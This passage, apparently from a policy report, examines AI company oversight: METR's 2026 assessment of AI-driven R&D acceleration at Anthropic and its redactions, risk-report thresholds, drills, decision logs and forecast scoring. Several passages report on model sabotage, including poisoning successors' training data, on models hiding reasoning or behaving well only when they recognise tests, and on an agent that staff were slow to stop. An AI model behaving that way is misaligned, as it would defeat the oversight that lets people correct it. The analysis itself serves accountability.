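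Nobody yet inspects AI evaluators in that way. Desai (2026), an audit executive, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, and sees a large loophole in the White House Accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from a rule requiring them. Accreditation could expose incompetent evaluators, but if regulators copied it from ordinary cybersecurity audits, it might favour large firms with good paperwork over small groups that know how to detect a deceptive model.

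The question has become urgent for companies that have said less about their plans. On 3 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, met White House officials along with Anthropic and OpenAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. The commitments it lists include dates but no terms for access or publication. Google and Meta have some experience, since both took part in METR's exercise in the spring. But the meeting left only 19 business days before the deadline, and the European code's example of a public call lasts 20, so a company that hadn't already started looking would probably hire someone it knew.

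## METR's 2026 assessment inside Anthropic as a worked case

In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The public has a strong interest in the answer, because if AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly. Rivals are interested too, because data explaining one company's speed could help them match it. Anthropic handled this conflict by giving METR very deep access and then removing most of the best evidence from the public report.

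### Eleven weeks of access

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October and came out on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would soon slow it down. METR took no fee, as usual. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had begun the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He also said the work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September.

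METR saw test scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and answers. It also saw records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how much computing it used. thezvi, who quotes METR's list, also mentions headcount, the code staff produced, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees had contributed to progress. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of topics set in advance but left out the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR would have found relevant.

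Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believed they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help saved time, but it also meant METR relied on people who worked for the company and probably had their own views about the answer. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter assessment might have reached a different conclusion.

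### Measuring the pace

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number for each model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For example, if they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio of the new rate to the old one would be 1.9.

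METR found a ratio of 1.9 between Anthropic's recent and earlier pace of progress, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in 18 to 34 months at the earlier pace. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

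That range is sensibly wider than the confidence interval, which can't account for every fault in the measure. The AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

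Anthropic had published lower estimates of the speed-up, first 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and later about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores that most weaken this argument come from models outsiders can't test.

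Public data offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures, so the general pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's index. But the paper attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a new kind of product, and came out in April, too early to cover the summer's models. It therefore can't confirm that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

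### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI use, though it considered this number very uncertain. If the estimate were exact, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the ratio, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said AI mostly helped human researchers and was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

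Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had also criticized the small sample and framing of a staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report.

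The two figures may be less contradictory than they look. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a large gain for researchers could produce a much smaller one for the company. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasons that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms previously accounted for slightly more than half of all progress, as in the earlier estimate, they would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast.

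Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute provides no additional speed-up, improving algorithms 2.8 times as fast takes about eight times as much effective labour (2.8²). Cotra herself uses a range of two to three times for the speed of algorithmic improvement, which means four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her labour estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

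Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 that staff reported. The agreement adds little support because her model is very simple and the polls are unreliable. If experiments matter more than she assumes, researchers would need a larger boost to double the pace, and the doubling would be harder to believe.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, whereas it announced only narrowly defined redactions for METR's embedded team in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

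METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The list below gives the main gaps, including those Cotra and thezvi identified.

| Subject | What readers can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether progress has doubled | The AECI result, and summaries of polls and interviews | Much of the other evidence of acceleration |
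| Whether AI is the main cause | METR's conclusion and its uncertainty | The main reasons for it |
| Whether a bottleneck will slow progress within a year | That METR found no significant one, and its doubts | The analysis of the possible bottlenecks |
| What METR examined | A summary list | The detailed description |

METR acknowledged that the report did not achieve "transparency about evidence". Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Readers can't weigh that material or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Redaction would have done less damage if the data had been unambiguous.

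There is some reason to trust that judgement, because METR's staff had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to prevent a clear acceleration, and changed their minds in response to the evidence. But this can't replace the missing analysis of bottlenecks, on which the most alarming reactions depend. Cotra argues that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Whether it will be self-reinforcing depends largely on whether a shortage of computing power, data or ideas limits it.

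### Whether the reason for the redactions can be checked

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also said in his public statement that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would mean "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

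The roadmap argument is plausible. A rival that knew which research tasks gained most from AI, and which expected obstacles turned out not to matter, could skip some failed experiments. Suppose, using invented rates, that this knowledge raised a rival's progress from 1.5 to 1.6 times the old rate for six months. The rival would gain about 18 days of progress at the old rate (0.1 × 6 months), which is more than enough to deserve a serious review.

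Karnofsky's check can't settle the matter, because a company that cared only about profit would keep the same information secret. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors would probably welcome news that it was improving its models twice as fast and want it to keep the method from competitors. McCandlish deserves credit for stating the commercial reason openly, but readers still don't know how much of the missing evidence they would have seen if that reason hadn't applied.

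METR is in a better position to judge, since it has read both versions and sells no competing model. It could sort the redacted passages by whether publishing them would help a rival build more powerful AI, only hurt Anthropic's sales, or do both, and publish the number in each group. A contract could give every evaluator the right to do this. Many passages would fall in the last group, because information that helps a rival catch up usually also hurts sales.

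A second evaluator could also read all 100 pages in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR's interpretation. Readers would then no longer depend on one organisation's judgement, though this would not show whether Anthropic's secrecy was justified. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give the evidence to people with the power to act on it. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if the report could not have been published otherwise.

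The company could also put an expiry date on each redaction. Rivals may discover a widely known internal method within four to eight months, so evidence that would help them in November may be of very little use to them by the following summer. The public would get the evidence too late to influence decisions made in the meantime, but could still check whether METR had read it correctly. Anthropic's view of such secrets also seems able to change quickly. A month after METR's report, it published its pretraining loss curve in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

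### The August risk report and its private version

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The report was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated this claim.

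Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

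The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true number might be lower. But a reader told that the speed-up is below two could imagine 1.2 or 1.9, and would not know that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. Rivals would have learned almost nothing about how to go faster from "roughly two, with considerable uncertainty". The roadmap argument is therefore a poor defence of this omission, even if it justifies many of the later redactions. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

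The omission mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of progress as a warning. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it acknowledged a chance that the true figure was above two, so it could not confidently rule out a crossing.

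### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. The policy's test is two years of progress in one year, and she reads it as covering progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.

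METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't prove Cotra right, because the interval runs from well below two to well above it. The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Cotra reads the policy as requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 10 per cent higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.7.

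But the word "expects" supports Cotra. A company at 1.7 or 1.9 that sees no obstacle to further acceleration over the next year has reason to expect to reach two, and METR found no convincing evidence of such an obstacle. If Anthropic said it did not expect to reach two, it would have to explain why it expected progress to level off just short of the threshold. Crossing the threshold would force Anthropic to consider a delay, but it would not automatically stop the company's work, because its promise to delay depends partly on its lead over competitors.

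McCandlish, who oversees the policy as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, has publicly defended withholding evidence about whether the company has reached one of the policy's thresholds. On 5 November he promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic, where the company stands against its policy, and its new safety and security measures. Outsiders can check the threshold claim only if Anthropic states its central estimate, the range it considers plausible and the earlier rate it uses for comparison. Anthropic could also let METR compare the public and private versions before publication. In August, that might have corrected the wording about a factor of two immediately. Instead, readers waited 12 weeks to learn what the private version said.

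## Rehearsing the decisions and reviewing them afterwards

A year before the August 2026 report, Anthropic practised writing a risk report and having METR check it. The company's policy did not yet require such a report, and the models were weak enough that a mistake would probably have done little harm. Karnofsky recommended practice in 2023 but did not describe how to do it. AI companies have since tried some kinds of rehearsal and promised others, but have published little about the results.

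### Four ways to practise

The simplest rehearsal is to run the whole procedure on a real decision that matters little, such as whether to publish a training trick that saves 1 per cent of the computing. This shows whether the forms make sense and whether reviewers have time to complete them properly, but not what the CEO will do when a launch is worth a billion dollars. The rehearsal takes a few days of staff time and delays a harmless paper.

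A tabletop exercise comes closer to that, because its writers can invent any stakes. It tests how senior people weigh conflicting aims and whether they agree on who decides. It takes half a day of their time, plus several days for someone to write the case. But nobody loses money in a game, so players may hold back a product that they would launch in real life.

In an unannounced drill, staff receive an alert or a request that they believe is real. Drills are best at measuring how quickly staff respond. One might have shown OpenAI beforehand that its staff would be slow to stop a misbehaving agent, as they were in September 2026. A company can test its handling of access requests more easily, by having a friendly academic ask for checkpoints and note how long the answer takes. But drills interrupt work, and staff who have been through several may start to doubt real alarms.

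The company can also remove the outcome from an old case file and ask people to decide the case again. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people judged the same medical decision more harshly when told it had turned out badly. Removing the outcome avoids this bias. The exercise takes an afternoon, and someone has to reconstruct what the company knew at the time. GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra would be good cases, but their outcomes are well known, so a company would have to disguise them or choose more obscure ones.

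A company can also have two panels decide the same past cases separately. If the panels disagree often, the company's decisions depend heavily on who is on the panel. If each panel approved half the cases at random, they would still agree about half the time, so agreement on 12 of 20 cases would be little better than chance.

### Anthropic's pilot risk report

In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran the full process on a real case. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

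According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received full and redacted versions of a draft of the report on 20 August. It also saw a review by an internal Anthropic team assigned to find weaknesses in the argument. Anthropic and METR then exchanged questions and revisions until late October.

The most useful result was that Anthropic corrected a claim about its training. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's own judgement would depend on. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chains of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's staff presumably believed their first answer, and they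 corrected it only because an outside reviewer followed up.

METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, although some of the final ones were new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out the possibility that the models behaved well only because they recognised tests, which the university researcher also suspects.

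In the pilot, METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic allowed private interviews and asked for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. A company running a similar pilot could schedule the interviews in the first week.

Redaction went smoothly in the pilot. METR considered whether Anthropic's reasons were sound and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements, and found the cuts small and justified. The pilot gave both organisations practice at redaction, but it prepared them poorly for METR's 2026 report on the pace of research, where redaction deprived readers of much more.

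In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to require risk reports. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grade its progress, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

### Drills that companies promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version of its safety framework, set out plans for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" for emergencies and to test their responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". It put its preparedness team, which may no longer exist, in charge of the drills.

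The same document contains two invented cases. In one, staff find a better way to prompt a model and forecast that its successor will reach critical hacking abilities within six months. The advisory group accepts the forecast, the CEO approves the group's plan, and the board doesn't overrule him. Nobody disagrees in the other case either. The cases illustrate the paperwork well enough, but they would make weak drills because they don't test what happens when the CEO wants to launch and his advisers don't. They also allow far more time than OpenAI had with Astra.

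In April 2025 OpenAI said it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favor of an approach it described as more durable, continuously attacking its own safeguards to see whether they hold. That work is valuable, but it tests filters and monitors, while a drill tests whether executives will act on what the monitors detect. OpenAI could restore the drills in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

OpenAI still holds some exercises. In October 2026 a spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relayed an Axios report. Fakti.bg's *AI companies are preparing for a possible catastrophic crisis* adds that the scenarios discussed in the industry include a group of AI agents going out of control during internal testing, and that Anthropic declined to comment.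 The companies are also planning for the political aftermath, such as a temporary freeze on advanced AI. Such planning is sensible, but it deals with what happens after a disaster, and companies make their decisions about papers, products and access earlier.

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to prepare for pausing training if a model reached a danger threshold, for a security incident involving model weights, and for severe faults in released models. It said it would run exercises to make sure it was ready. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have published an account of rehearsing a pause. Rehearsal matters more now that Anthropic has stressed that it may pause even when its policy doesn't require it, because its leaders would have to make that decision without a rule.

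OpenAI has actually paused training. A real pause is better evidence that leaders will accept a loss than any exercise is. But the company learns to handle pauses better only if someone records when each person found out about the problem, who hesitated and why.

### What exercises have taught in AI and elsewhere

The best-documented game about AI development is Intelligence Rising, in which players act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Races between players were destabilising, and cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress.

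These games help people notice problems they had not considered. They are weak evidence about how real leaders would behave, because the designers' assumptions shape what happens and players risk nothing. The lessons from Intelligence Rising are also based on facilitators' observations, without a comparison group.

Maternity staff at Southmead Hospital in Bristol practised handling births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. Tim Draycott and colleagues compared four years before this training with four years after it, and found that the proportion of these births in which the baby was injured fell from 9.3 per cent (30 of 324) to 2.3 per cent (6 of 262). The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospital may have contributed, but staff also used the recommended techniques far more often after the training.

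An AI company can't expect such a clear result. The Bristol staff practised techniques that doctors already knew were right, and the emergency occurred in about 2 per cent of births, often enough to count the injuries. An AI company may face only a few serious decisions a year, and experts will disagree about the right answer. It can more realistically measure whether people decide faster, notice more of the relevant facts and know who is in charge.

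Exercises also do little good if nobody acts on the results. In 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. It had not completed some of the recommended improvements when Covid-19 arrived. Each fault an exercise reveals therefore needs a named person responsible for fixing it and a deadline.

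### A half-day exercise

Half a day is enough for a useful exercise. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise that the US cybersecurity agency ran in June 2024, with more than 50 experts responding to a simulated incident involving an AI system. The results contributed to a written guide for responding to such incidents. A company rehearsing its own decisions needs fewer people, provided they are the ones who would make those decisions.

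In the exercise below, eight people play their own roles: the CEO, the senior scientist who decides on papers, the person who decides on access, the hazard reviewer, the leader of the research team, and the heads of sales, security and press. A facilitator plays everyone outside the company. Two observers take notes, one of them from the board's safety committee. The session lasts four hours, which comes to 44 hours of staff time for the 11 people.

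The players receive a five-page briefing the day before. The research team has found a training method that uses 30 per cent less computing, and the conference deadline is in ten days. The sales team wants to use the method to launch the accounting assistant at a 30 per cent lower price. According to a footnote on the last page, models trained this way recognise tests about twice as often.

| Time | Day in the story | What happens | What the players must do |
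|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1 | The research leader asks to publish, and sales asks for a launch on day 9 | Write down privately what they would decide, and the chance that a rival matches the method within six months |
| 9:40 | 3 | A university researcher asks for three checkpoints, to study whether the model recognises tests | Answer her, or give her a date for an answer |
| 10:15 | 5 | A rival posts a preprint on a similar method that saves 15 per cent | Revise the forecast and reconsider the paper |
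| 10:45 | | Break | |
| 11:00 | 6 | A journalist has a leaked memo with the 30 per cent figure and wants a comment within 20 minutes | Agree a reply, and decide whether the leak changes anything else |
| 11:30 | 7 | The facilitator sends the senior scientist out of the room for 20 minutes, while sales says that customers already expect the launch | Find out who can decide on the paper |
| 11:50 | 8 | No further news | Make all three decisions and record the reasons |
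| 12:20 | | Discussion until 13:00 | Agree what to fix, who will do it and by when |

The players should know that there will be surprises, but not what they are. The company may still have an advantage to protect after the preprint, although players will be tempted to conclude otherwise. If the rival's method really saves 15 per cent and rests on the same idea, the company's version would still let its users get about 1.21 times as much training from the same chips as the rival's would (0.85 ÷ 0.70). By the earlier formula, that is slightly more than half of the original advantage.

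The journalist knows how much the method saves but not how it works, so the leak is a weak reason to publish the algorithm. The leak may tempt the security chief to refuse every outsider, including the university researcher, who had nothing to do with it.

The three decisions can also conflict. If the company withholds the method but advertises a 30 per cent price cut, rivals may guess that it has found a large saving. The company may have good reason to keep the algorithm secret, but if the rival's similar method has the side effect described in the footnote, other developers need to know. The players could publish a warning about the side effect without revealing the algorithm, and give the researcher her checkpoints so that she can test for the effect.

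The exercise has no single right answer, so the observers record how the players reach their decisions. They note when someone first names the person who decides, whether anyone estimates the acceleration, who mentions the footnote, and whether the researcher gets a reply. They also compare the final decisions with the private answers from 9:00. If every decision matches the CEO's private answers, the discussion may have changed nothing, but his initial answers may also have been right.

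In the discussion, the observers should read out their notes before the players explain themselves, because people soon remember their own conduct as more orderly than it was. Six months later, the company can run a new scenario that tests the same weaknesses to see whether the fixes worked.

### Keeping a decision log

For real decisions, a written log does the observers' work. The entry for the training method might read:

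> On 3 March, the senior scientist decided to publish the measured savings at the conference and hold back the algorithm until 3 July. The research leader disagreed and wanted to publish everything now. We are delaying the algorithm because waiting four months cuts the estimated lasting speed-up from nine days to three, though university groups will have to wait for the method. We forecast a 70 per cent chance that a rival publishes or ships an equivalent method by 3 September, and a 15 per cent chance that our algorithm leaks before July. We will reconsider at once if anyone publishes an equivalent method.

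Someone has to write the entry before the company announces the decision, because reasons written afterwards tend to fit what happened. The entry should record who disagreed, by name or role, so that later readers can see who foresaw a problem. METR gave Anthropic similar advice after the pilot, recommending more predictions in advance and a clearer statement of which evidence would change the conclusion.

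A log can also be used in a lawsuit or leaked, and people who worry about that will write bland entries. The company can limit who reads the most sensitive entries, but the board should receive the log automatically. OpenAI promised its board this kind of documentation in 2023 but left the promise out of the 2025 version of its framework.

Companies often look back only when something has gone wrong. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it may hold a retrospective after a safety incident "if needed". Such a rule would never trigger a review of a reckless launch that happened to do no harm. A better sample of decisions to review would include every override, every decision that has reached its review date and a few routine cases picked at random. The reviewer should judge whether the reasons for each decision were sound given the facts available at the time before looking at the outcome.

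### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* measures how far a forecast was from what happened. The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

If the reviewer gives a 70 per cent chance that a rival will match the result within six months and one does, the score is 0.09, or (0.7 − 1)². If no rival does, the score is 0.49, or (0.7 − 0)². Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

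One score is very little evidence of how well a reviewer forecasts. A reviewer who says 70 per cent about events that happen 70 per cent of the time will average 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. It takes roughly 80 independent forecasts of this kind to distinguish that difference clearly from luck. A company that logs 20 decisions a year, with four forecasts each, would need about a year. It can learn something sooner by checking whether the forecasts are consistently wrong in one direction, for example if rivals keep matching its secrets in half the time that reviewers expected.

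Some forecasts can't be checked. If the company publishes its method, nobody will find out when rivals would have discovered it on their own. If it refuses the university researcher, it won't learn what she would have found in the checkpoints. This makes wrongly refusing access an especially easy mistake to repeat. The company could randomly grant one in five of the safe requests it would otherwise narrowly refuse, and see how often those researchers find something important.

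### Signs that a procedure is only for show

The clearest sign of an empty procedure is that it never changes a decision, but a short run of unchanged decisions is weak evidence. If reviewers ought to change one decision in ten, there is still a 35 per cent chance that they will change none in ten reviews. Over 40 reviews, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent.

Reviewers may find nothing to object to because authors who expect a strict review remove the dangerous details before they submit a paper. To test whether reviewers would object, the company can submit a made-up proposal with a serious fault. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested a delay is also useful, because it shows that the committee has affected at least some launches.

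Each year, a company should count the decisions that review changed, the overrides and the late reviews. Suppose it completes 60 reviews, of which 9 changed the decision, 2 ended in an override and 14 were late. Those totals look healthy but could hide problems. If 12 of the 14 late reviews were access requests, the company has been turning researchers away by making them wait. If all 9 changes were delays, reviewers may be ignoring the benefits of openness. The log should also describe what changed, because reviewers will start asking for trivial changes if managers reward them for a high number.

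Other warning signs also need checking before anyone draws a conclusion.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company announces launch dates before the review starts | The dates are provisional | Count how many have moved because of a review |
| Log entries are dated after the announcement | Someone was slow to write up a real discussion | Compare them with emails and minutes |
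| Advisers always agree with the CEO | The cases were easy | Collect their views privately before the meeting |
| Every exception to the rules speeds up a launch | There have been only two or three exceptions | Look at several years together |
| Forecasts are too vague to be wrong | Staff have had no training in forecasting | Ask a stranger to score them |
| Exercises find the same faults each year | The repairs take a long time | Check for a named person, a budget and a date |

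An outside audit can miss all of this if the auditor checks only whether staff followed the steps. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments, and specified that the review would focus on compliance rather than substantive outcomes. A company could pass such a review by completing every form on time, even if it launched everything it had planned to. The auditor should also ask for the decisions that the company's own review changed most, read the log entries, and interview the people who had wanted a different decision.
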